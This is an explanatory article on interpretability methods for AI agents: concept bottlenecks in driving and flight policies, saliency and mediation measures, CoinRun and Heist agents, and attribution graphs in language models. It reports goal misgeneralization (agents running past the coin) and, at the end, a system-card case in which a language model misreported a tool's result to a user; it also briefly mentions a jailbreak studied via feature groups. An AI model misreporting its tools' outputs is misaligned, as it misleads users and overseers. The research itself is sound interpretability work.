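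In the cyclist case, the car reliably stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The concepts on the display indicated that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and follow-up analyses confirmed that a separate emergency system had braked when the car got too close. After seeing the explanation, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

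Saliency values for the planner could not have explained this stop, because they divide up the planner's output, h(c), which was a path the car did not follow. The car's action was B(h(c), s), where B is the backup system and s is the sensor data it uses. Every route through the planner passed through the concept bottleneck, but s reached the backup system without passing through it. The driver learned something useful from the absence of an expected concept. The follow-up analyses mattered because a missing concept can also mean that the encoder failed to recognise it.

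In a third case, involving parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that computes the concepts alongside the decision without feeding them into it, so the displayed concepts could not have caused the car's behavior. The case may still show that such a display helps a driver, but it is not evidence about bottlenecks.

The same distinction applies to the online studies. The 2024 preprint reports one with 120 participants. MIT News describes studies based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. A concept that varies with the car's behaviour can help people predict that behaviour without causing it.

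### When the wrong concept carries the effect

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the final part of the planner acts only on the concepts. He concludes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." Some part of the concept layer must account for the decision to brake, but that part may not be the concept a person would pick out from the display.

Suppose the toy agent's bottleneck has slots for "obstacle ahead" and "wet road", and a concept counts as present if its activation is above 0.5. On dry roads, the wet-road activation is 0.02 if the way is clear and 0.04 if there is an obstacle, so the road is correctly labeled dry in both cases. But if the head multiplies this activation by 100 and ignores the other slot, an obstacle raises the brake logit by 2 through "wet road". The agent then brakes while the display correctly shows "obstacle ahead" and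 a dry road, even though ablating "obstacle ahead" would not change the agent's action.

Researchers call this concept leakage. Accurate labels cannot rule it out, because they depend only on which side of the threshold an activation falls, while the head can use the exact value. Saliency values would reveal it. Measured from the frame with a clear road, they would attribute the action entirely to "wet road" and not to "obstacle ahead". A display of active concepts should therefore also show each concept's contribution to the action.

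### Measuring the effect that passes through each concept

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how often the right concept carries the effect in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. One of them, Julie Shah, was also a senior author of the CW-Net study. The team used mediation analysis, a method from economics and epidemiology that splits a total effect into direct and indirect effects, as in the "collision risk" example. A variable that carries an indirect effect is called a mediator. In a bottleneck policy, the concepts are the mediators and the direct effect is zero, because the input affects the output only through the concepts. The total effect is therefore the sum of the concepts' indirect effects plus any interaction between them.

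In one of their tasks, a simulated aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres. The four concepts form two pairs, "lead pursuit" (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft) and "lag pursuit" (it points behind), and "climb" and "dive". Exactly one concept from each pair is present at any time. To measure the effects, Rountree and colleagues compare two groups of test inputs whose labels differ in one swap, such as "lead pursuit, climb" and "lead pursuit, dive". For each test input, they find similar inputs in both groups and record their concept activations. They then feed mixtures of these activations to the head, taking some slots from the first group and the rest from the second. Both slots of the swapped pair always come from the same group, so that no mixture has the aircraft climbing and diving at once.

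A slot's indirect effect is the change in the output when that slot switches from the first group to the second. Rountree and colleagues average this change over every order of switching, which makes it a Shapley value. Suppose switching the climb-and-dive pair alone changes the pitch command by 0.6, switching the lead-pursuit slot alone changes it by 0.1, and switching both changes it by 1.0. The pair adds 0.6 if it switches first and 0.9 if it switches second, averaging 0.75. The lead-pursuit slot adds 0.1 if it switches first and 0.4 if it switches second, averaging 0.25. The lead-pursuit slot can affect the command even though its label stays the same, because its activations differ between climbs and dives.

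This procedure uses only slot values that the encoder produced on real inputs, unlike a comparison with zero. The mixtures can still be unusual because they combine slot values from different inputs.

Finally, the researchers divide each slot's effect by the sum over all slots and add up the shares of the concepts labelled present. If the explanation is faithful, the total should be close to 100%. In the flight task, however, the score includes a slot only in comparisons where its own label stays the same. In the example, it would compare the 0.25 for lead pursuit with the effect of lag pursuit and leave out the 0.75 for the pair that changed. A score of 95% therefore means that present concepts account for 95% of the effect from slots with unchanged labels, not 95% of the whole difference between climbing and diving.

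### Training concepts to carry their own effects

Rountree and colleagues also built the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), which is meant to score well on this measure. Like CW-Net, it keeps the first part of a trained policy and learns to imitate the policy's actions through a concept layer. But each concept's slot in that layer can hold a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent the concept's form, such as how sharp a turn is. The head has no added constants before its last step, so a slot of zeros adds nothing to the output.

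Training also includes three penalties. Let h(c) be the output with every slot at its actual value, h(0) the output with every slot at zero, and D_j the change from h(0) when only slot j is switched on.

The sufficiency penalty requires the concepts labelled present to produce the expert's action y by themselves:

‖h(0) + Σ D_j − y‖², summing over the concepts that are present.

The independence penalty requires the separate contributions to add up to the full change:

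‖h(c) − h(0) − Σ D_j‖², summing over all concepts.

The earlier braking example with a threshold would fail the independence requirement. The obstacle alone gives 1 and the wet road alone gives 0, but together they give 2, so the penalty is (2 − 0 − 1)² = 1. If the penalty were zero and only these two concepts were present, ablation and the Shapley value would agree on each concept's contribution. Training with this penalty can therefore remove some of the ambiguity in dividing the credit. But it also discourages policies in which two facts matter only in combination, and good driving may depend on such combinations.

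The necessity penalty applies to concepts labelled absent. A second model learns to produce vectors like those each concept has when present. During training, it inserts such a vector into an absent concept's slot, and the penalty is the squared change in the output. Rountree and colleagues want absent concepts to have no effect, but the penalty can also discourage effects a concept should have when present. The first toy agent, for example, has a brake logit of 2a1 + a2. On a dry road with an obstacle, inserting "wet road" raises the logit by 1, as it should, and the penalty discourages this. The problem is smaller in their own tasks, where inserting "dive" while "climb" is active would create a combination that never occurs. The penalty also has only a tenth of the weight of the error in the action.

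An optional fourth penalty prevents one present concept from accounting for the effect of all the others by requiring each present concept to have at least an equal share.

### Results for aircraft, driving and birds

The other two tasks were CarRacing, a simple driving game with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right", and recognizing 200 bird species from 112 visual attributes such as "has yellow belly". The table gives the percentage of the effect that passed through concepts labelled present. The last row gives the percentage expected if every concept had the same effect.

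| Network | Aircraft | CarRacing | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net with the penalties | 94.5 | 89.8 | not tested |
| CCW-Net without the penalties | 88.1 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| CW-Net | 50.0 | 33.1 | not tested |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | not tested | not tested | 41.6 |
| Equal effects | 50 | 33 | about 6 |

CW-Net correctly identified lead or lag pursuit 91.2% of the time, climbing or diving 98.2% of the time, and the CarRacing concepts 90.0% of the time. Yet the effects of its slots on the output were spread as if the labels made no difference. The CarRacing result is the stronger evidence against CW-Net. Only one concept is present at a time in CarRacing, so every swap includes it, and its score is the combined effect of the two slots whose labels changed. In CW-Net, those two slots together changed the output about as much as the single slot whose label stayed the same.

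This is strong evidence that the bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee that the effect passes through the right concept. It doesn't show that the explanations in the Motional car were wrong, because Rountree and colleagues tested CW-Net's design in a flight simulator and a game and didn't test the planner used on the road. Checking those explanations would require the same measurement on the car's planner.

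Most of the improvement came from CCW-Net's design rather than the penalties. On the flight task, the design accounts for 38.1 of the 44.5 percentage points separating the two networks. When Rountree and colleagues added the penalties to CW-Net's own design, its share rose only to 51.7%, and its error in imitating the pilot policy nearly doubled.

The high score on CarRacing also came with less accurate imitation of the original driver. That version of CCW-Net used a single number per concept, and its squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, though the researchers judged by eye that both could complete the task. With 16 numbers per concept, the error fell to 0.0031, but the share of the effect also fell, to 71.9%. Three coarse concepts may not contain enough information to steer precisely, in which case a network that imitates the driver well must use other information too.

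The bird result rests on a simpler test. Rountree and colleagues set each attribute to absent in turn and compared the changes in the output. This favours CCW-Net, in which absent attributes are already close to zero and add nothing at zero. Still, the ordinary bottleneck's score is a useful warning. It labelled 97.7% of the attributes correctly, but attributes that were absent carried 58.4% of the effect. Only about seven attributes are present in a typical image, so many small leaks can add up. (Always answering "absent" would already be right about 94% of the time.)

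### Wrong labels and a meaningless concept

Incorrect labels did far more harm than missing ones. In a larger version of CCW-Net for the flight task, labelling only a tenth of the data lowered the share of the effect in the present concepts from 97.3% to 93.3%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Corrupting a tenth of the labels lowered it to 71.6%. Concept accuracy for the two kinds of pursuit barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.2%, and the network imitated the pilot policy as well as before, so checking only accuracy and performance would not have revealed the problem. On CarRacing, corrupting a tenth of the labels lowered the share from 75.3% to 61.8%, and corrupting a fifth lowered it to 44.9%.

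The researchers also added a placebo concept, which should have had no bearing on the flying. In the smaller network, it carried 98.2% of the effect when they trained without the penalties and 28.2% when they trained with them. The penalties matter much more here than the main results suggest. But even 28.2% is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a list of concepts without knowing which ones the policy needs.

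Disentanglement, another common safeguard, trains a network to keep separate factors in separate slots, but it did not help either. One such network, iVAE, had a perfect disentanglement score on the flight task, yet only 47.6% of the effect passed through the concepts that were present.

### Attention weights are not saliency values

Some bottleneck policies have heads that use attention, which turns scores for concepts into weights, as it does for positions in a text. A large weight does not necessarily mean a large contribution, although the weights appear to provide saliency values without any further calculation.

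CCW-Net's head shows why this can be wrong. Suppose two of the four flight concepts are present with a score of 1 each, and the other two slots are zero. A slot of zeros has a score of 0 but still gets some weight, because the weights are proportional to e raised to the score. The present concepts get about 37% each and the absent ones 13% each. The absent concepts contribute nothing, since their weights multiply zeros. Setting one present concept to zero also raises the other's weight from 37% to 48%, so the measured effect of the ablation includes a change in the other concept's contribution.

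*Escaping Local Views*, the study of cooperating agents in a combat game, explicitly treats attention weights as the importance of concepts. The game is a set of battles from StarCraft II. Each agent has 16 concept slots, and slot k has two weights. The first, α_k, depends on how well the concept matches a summary of the whole team's situation. The second, β_k, depends on how it combines with the concepts of teammates. The Q-value of an action is then

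Q = w · Σ_k (α_k + β_k) c_k + b,

where c_k is the concept's list of numbers, and w and b belong to the action.

The weights α_k and β_k are the same for every action, so they cannot explain why an agent chose one action over another. The concept's contribution to the difference between attacking and retreating is

(α_k + β_k) × (w_attack − w_retreat) · c_k.

Suppose "enemy nearby" has a total weight of 0.6 and adds 0.6 to the Q-values of both attacking and retreating, while "own health" has a weight of 0.2, and its w · c is −1 for attacking and 2 for retreating. "Enemy nearby" has three times the weight but doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to both actions. "Own health" raises the Q-value of retreating by 0.6 relative to attacking. This calculation takes little more work than reading off the weights. But it holds the weights fixed even though they also depend on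 the concepts, so it gives a concept's direct contribution, not the full effect of changing that concept.

### Switching concepts on and off in StarCraft

The StarCraft study also tested its concepts by intervention. The policy had learned them without labels, so the researchers named each slot afterwards by measuring which part of the observation it affected most when a decoder rebuilt the observation from the concepts. They required each part to have its own slot, so every part was matched even if no slot fit it well. The naming also depends on the decoder, which plays no role in choosing actions.

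The researchers tested 11 concepts, including the three mentioned at the start, by holding each fully off or fully on in a battle of three units against five. All 22 settings lowered the win rate, but by very different amounts. The slot for the first enemy, whose activation had followed that enemy through an episode, gave a win rate of 10% when off and 20% when on. For the two teammates' slots, the win rate stayed between 80% and 90%. With ten games per setting, falls to one or two wins are convincing, but a fall from ten wins to nine is no evidence of an effect, because a policy that wins 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

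Holding a concept permanently off did more harm than holding it permanently on for seven of the 11 concepts. But holding "first enemy" on was nearly as harmful as holding it off, which is consistent with the suspicion that part of the harm comes from freezing the value.

The two settings also do not remove the concept's information. Each slot mixes two vectors, one for presence and one for absence:

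c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻,

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The network computes both vectors from what the agent has observed. Setting p to 0 leaves c⁻ in place, which still changes from moment to moment and can pass information to the head. A small drop in the win rate therefore doesn't prove that a concept is unimportant. Replacing the whole slot with its average would be a better test.

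### Interventions on clusters in Go

Ranking the concepts in the bottleneck by frequency would have put the clusters in Pravetz's Go agent in the wrong order. Apart from the four with the largest drops, no cluster that Pravetz tested lowered the win rate by as much as five percentage points.

Pravetz replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever the cluster came up, so these drops show how much a random move hurts play in those positions. They don't isolate what information the policy got from the cluster number, since a policy might also play well there by always making the same sensible move. Replacing the number itself tests its influence more directly. For half of the positions, at least 80% of the replacements changed the move, while in others few or none did.

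Win rate is also a weak measure here. In one experiment, Pravetz connected a policy to another agent's clusters in a way that mapped every position to the same choice, and the policy still won 97.2% of its games. A third agent, trained to copy the Go program, assigned every position in play to a single cluster, and its bottleneck policy won 98%. Every action of that agent passed through its concept layer, but the concept never changed, so it could not explain why the agent preferred one move to another.

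## Following game-playing agents through an episode

An agent usually makes hundreds of decisions before it loses a game, and it may not be obvious which of them to explain. In 2020, researchers built a display that shows saliency values for hidden concepts on every frame, so a person can replay an episode and look for when something went wrong. The network was tiny by current standards, but it is a good case to work through in detail because the researchers also edited it to test the concepts they had found.

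### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right end of the level. A program generates each level at random. The agent has no memory and sees one 64×64-pixel image at a time. Two grey squares in the top left corner of the image show the agent's speed. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

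The network outputs a value estimate and a probability for each action. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

The researchers cut the network at the third of its five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, each of which detects one pattern at every position in the image, so every activation belongs to one channel and one position. No connections skip the layer, so everything that influences the value estimate passes through it. The researchers computed integrated gradients there with a baseline of zero and ten points along the line. A positive saliency value means that the activation raises the estimate of the agent's chances, and a negative one means that it lowers the estimate.

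### From 32 channels to a few objects

With 32 channels at every position, there are far too many values to read on each frame. To reduce them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a combination of a few patterns. They computed saliency values for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table S, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

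S ≈ W H.

Each row of H is a pattern across the 32 channels, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern at one position. Saliency values can be negative, so the researchers put the positive values and the sizes of the negative ones in separate rows. With four patterns, the method picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent itself and enemies moving right. Most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation mainly selected channels.

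The researchers also tried factorising the activations instead of the saliency values. The toy driving agent shows why saliency values work better. Its activations were 3.0 for "daylight", 1.0 for "obstacle ahead" and 0.8 for "wet road". Suppose these occur at different positions and there is room for only one pattern. Factorising the activations to minimise squared error keeps "daylight", because omitting it would add 9 to the error, compared with 1 for "obstacle ahead" and 0.64 for "wet road". But daylight has no effect on braking, so its saliency value is 0. The saliency values are 2.0 for "obstacle ahead" and 0.8 for "wet road", so factorising those values keeps "obstacle ahead".

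*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) later applied a similar idea to sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoders use gradients as well as activations to decide which features stay active on a given input. With the same number of active features, their reconstructions preserved the original network's performance better, and there was evidence that their features were more effective for steering. The drawback of this approach is that the choice of concepts depends on the output, so patterns based on the value estimate can leave out a concept that affects only which action the agent takes.

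To name a pattern, the researchers looked at the image patches where it was most active. These extreme examples can be misleading. All the examples for one pattern contained buzzsaws, so the researchers labelled it "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", but during play it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw. They also searched for the strongest example at each position, and found that a pattern for coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which shows that the agent is moving right at full speed.

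In the display, each pattern has its own colour, and larger spots on the frame mark larger saliency values. The display is readable because the values are concentrated in a few places. In one frame, the ten largest values, each for one pattern at one position, made up more than 80% of the total absolute saliency. Whatever the patterns fail to reproduce appears as a separate residual, which was often large when the network's output was extreme.

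### What the replays revealed

In one failed level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw. It drifted too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. Bad luck often contributed, since the agent chooses its actions at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. The researchers picked these cases for their clarity. The displayed values explained the agent's forecast of success, so the researchers partly inferred the reason for a particular jump.

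The researchers found other errors by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate predicted. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The display showed a coin, but the game had only a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. At another point the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one frame because the network detected the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. The researchers called these errors hallucinations, and they were too brief to affect the agent's actions. A heatmap of the pixels might have highlighted the yellow-brown shape, but it would not have shown that the network detected it as a coin.

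### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers then tested two of the patterns by removing them from the network. If v is a pattern's direction across the channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any list of activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so the edited network ignores that direction on every frame. Since v was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting the channel. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

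| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures from buzzsaws became 34 times as common, while other kinds of failure remained about as frequent as before. This is good evidence that the pattern was labeled correctly. It also links the concept to the agent's actions, which the saliency values for the value estimate alone could not do. Removing the pattern for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, possibly because enemies can turn around.

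In the last row, where buzzsaws were invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so removing the pattern produced only about 39% of the possible increase. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. These may have contributed all along, but too weakly or in too scattered a way to form a pattern of their own. They may also have been redundant and mattered only once the pattern was removed, in which case saliency values for the intact network could have missed them entirely. The failure rates do not distinguish between these possibilities. The 39% figure also does not measure how much of the buzzsaw signal the pattern carried, because an agent with a weakened signal may still avoid most buzzsaws.

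### Obstacles that count as good news

Some saliency values had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw pattern had a positive value at one position and a negative value right beside it, although a buzzsaw should always be bad for the agent. The researchers' best guess was that features occurring together during training caused these errors.

They illustrated this with the coin and the long wall that both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. If c and w are 1 when the coin and the wall are visible and 0 otherwise, the network could learn

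change in value = αc + βw

with any α and β that add up to 2. It could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As long as the two always appear together, both versions make the same predictions, so training gives little reason to prefer one. In the second version, a saliency value of −1 for the wall correctly describes the network's calculation. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned that walls are dangerous.

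### An agent that ignores the coin

The network could also add nothing for the coin and all 2 points for the wall. Finding out what an agent has learned requires separating the coin from the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network from the 2020 study behaved the same way.

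Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In gradient maps of the input, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate was highest just before it. The agent had apparently learned a policy of moving right but a value estimate that favoured the wall. Even correct saliency values for the value estimate would therefore have given the wrong reason for the agent's actions.

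Members of the same team also used the 2020 display on levels where the coin had been moved. The display had shown the coin as a good sign on ordinary levels, but it generally did not on the new ones. The clear coin pattern was also gone, and several patterns now mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

A researcher who worked on the original display pointed out a problem with this comparison. The team had used the unfamiliar levels both to find the patterns and to compute the saliency values. The old coin direction might still have had some influence, but too little for the factorisation to select it. The team could check this by finding the patterns on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed while computing saliency values on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar levels also came from a version of the game without the speed squares, so they differed more from the network's training levels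 than the team had realised.

Even if the coin's saliency value did fall, the drop could have two causes. In the cut network, A might produce a smaller coin activation when the coin is in an unusual place, or F might give the same activation less weight. If the activation falls from 1 to 0.5 while its weight stays at 2, their product falls from 2 to 1. The product also falls to 1 if the activation stays at 1 and the weight falls from 2 to 1. The researcher thought both causes were probably involved.

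In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for the coin in the second-to-last layer of a similar agent. They trained a helper network to decide when an expert should take over, using levels where the coin was placed randomly. A helper that received the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the agent's hidden activations called the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the activations do not represent the coin at all. This conclusion is a little too strong, because calling the expert near ledges already worked very well, so training put little pressure on the helper to use a faint coin signal. An earlier layer might also detect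 coins without passing the information on.

The problem also affects networks that predict reward rather than choose actions. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to do this in CoinRun. They predicted reward accurately on ordinary test data but very inaccurately on unfamiliar images, and they did not adequately represent the relevant features. Interpretability tools showed that something was missing, but did not clearly show what the networks computed instead.

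### Varied levels and readable concepts

The 2020 researchers found human-readable concepts mainly in one layer, which represented the positions of objects. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects from level to level but keeps the artwork and rules the same. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network will usually develop readable features for an aspect of its training data, such as the arrangement of objects, if that aspect varies enough, and otherwise will not. A network trained on only a few levels can memorise what to do in each one, but with many varied levels it has to recognise buzzsaws wherever they appear.

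To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged whether the eight patterns found in each network were interpretable. The table shows the networks' average success rate on new levels and the average share of patterns judged interpretable.

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Patterns judged interpretable (%) |
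|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the patterns interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess from the display how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging patterns once they thought the trend was obvious.

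A more basic problem is that a pattern scored well only if its saliency values made sense, and the researchers did not think it made sense for background objects to matter. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took and to use the background to tell where it was. Saliency values that accurately showed this would have lowered the score. The scoring therefore creates some of the relationship between interpretability and success on new levels. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

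The coin-ignoring agents fit the hypothesis. Ordinary CoinRun levels differ in layout, but the coin is always at the end, so training doesn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These results only concern behaviour, and an agent can learn to pursue a coin without having one channel that a person could label "coin".

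### Several goals in the same channels

A study of an agent trained to find cheese in a maze gave some support to the idea of one channel per object. The researchers identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing those channels.

A recent study of an agent with several goals gives a more complicated picture. In the game Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network was small, with five convolutional layers, much like the CoinRun agent's, and was trained on an unlimited supply of random levels. In one experiment, the maze had a single object at the end of a corridor, either one of the keys or the gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell almost in parallel as the agent moved (correlation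 0.93 to 0.96 in two of the later layers). The objects differed mainly in the overall level of activation.

If the activation level matters, shifting it should change the agent's goal. In a maze with four open arms and no locks, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials without any shift. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around, but with the most extreme shifts it more often collected nothing.

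Negative activations seem to mark places the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end, as the agent collected one object after another. Adding a constant makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key. The shift might also redirect the agent through a mechanism it does not normally use.

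A more targeted experiment gives stronger evidence. The researcher set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, a value within their normal range, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the objects changed places, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior. The agent apparently used these channels to determine where to go, much as the robot policy π0.5 followed a route to the place where an object used to be.

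Labelling one of these channels "blue key" would be wrong even if it was active whenever the agent pursued the blue key, and a saliency value would not reveal the mistake. Suppose a channel activates at −3 at the position of a blue key and at −2 if a green key is there instead, and each unit below zero adds 1 to the logit for going there. With a baseline of zero, the channel's saliency value is 3 for the blue key and 2 for the green key. Either value shows that the channel favours going there, but neither identifies the key. If the baseline is the same maze with a green key in place of the blue one, the value is 1, which is the part that depends on the key being blue.

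Factorising the saliency values would not separate the keys either if they differed only in strength, because one pattern, scaled up or down, would fit them all. Sparse autoencoders trained on this network also learned features that responded to several objects at different levels, rather than a separate feature for each key. Setting a single feature to different values could send the agent to different objects, though most of the values that worked were far outside the normal range.

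In the first layer, by contrast, five channels could each identify a blue key with over 90% accuracy, and five others a red one. The network has channels for particular keys, but it combines them before it selects a target. A label that is correct for a channel in an early layer may therefore not fit any channel in the layer where the agent's goal can be changed most reliably.

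## Tracing the choices of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The CoinRun agent pressed one button per frame, so its network had one output for each possible action. But a language-model agent's command is a string of tokens, and the model computes a new set of logits for each token.

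The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the command to delete a file consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99. The command has a probability of about 18%, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about the first token. Saliency values for the third token might explain how the model completed the file name, but not why it chose to delete the file.

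The model may also settle on an action before it writes the first token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", they changed the last word only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Someone who looked for the cause only in the activations at the last few words would have missed it.

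Finally, there are far more features to consider. The CoinRun researchers worked with 32 channels, while Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features activated which others on one prompt, and how they led to the next token. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the input to an MLP layer, turns it into a few active features, and uses these to predict the output of that layer and later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Because the transcoder's features replace the MLP layers' computation, researchers can trace the influence of one feature on another. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* developed the method on an 18-layer language model.

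The second step fits the replacement to one prompt. The transcoder's predictions are never exact, so the researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives the same output as the original on this prompt.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives its weight as

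A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is its linear influence on the target. This is the same weight times activation that gave "obstacle ahead" its credit in the first toy agent, except that the target can be another feature. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 on "say Austin", "say a capital" has an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 2.0, and an error node contributes −0.4. The edges are 3.0, 2.0 and −0.4, so "say Austin" receives an input of 4.6, apart from any constant term. A large error node would mean that the named features leave much of the input unexplained.

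The full graph is too large to read. Lindsey and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then manually group features with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes".

In one example of the method, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined a two-step inference with a shortcut.

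The last step tests the graph on the original model. After fixing the names and groups of features, the researchers suppressed one group at a time. They set its activations to a negative multiple of their original values, which is a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

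The Sacramento result is the most convincing of these because the model had to produce a specific new answer, not just stop giving the old one. The changes in other features are weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a chosen layer at values set by the intervention, so some of these changes agree with the graph by construction. They regard the model's output as the best test. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

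Grouping features by hand takes time, a serious obstacle when an agent writes thousands of tokens. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients in both directions to group features by what activates them and what they affect. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that produced harmful advice, and could steer the model with them.

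### A misreported tool result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 applies an attribution graph to an agent's behaviour. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers suspected the model had deliberately misreported the result.

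The graph suggested a more benign explanation. The model had computed the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 91" was active at the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's result. Both influenced the answer through attention, but the earlier one had the stronger effect. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report, so they could not have caused it.

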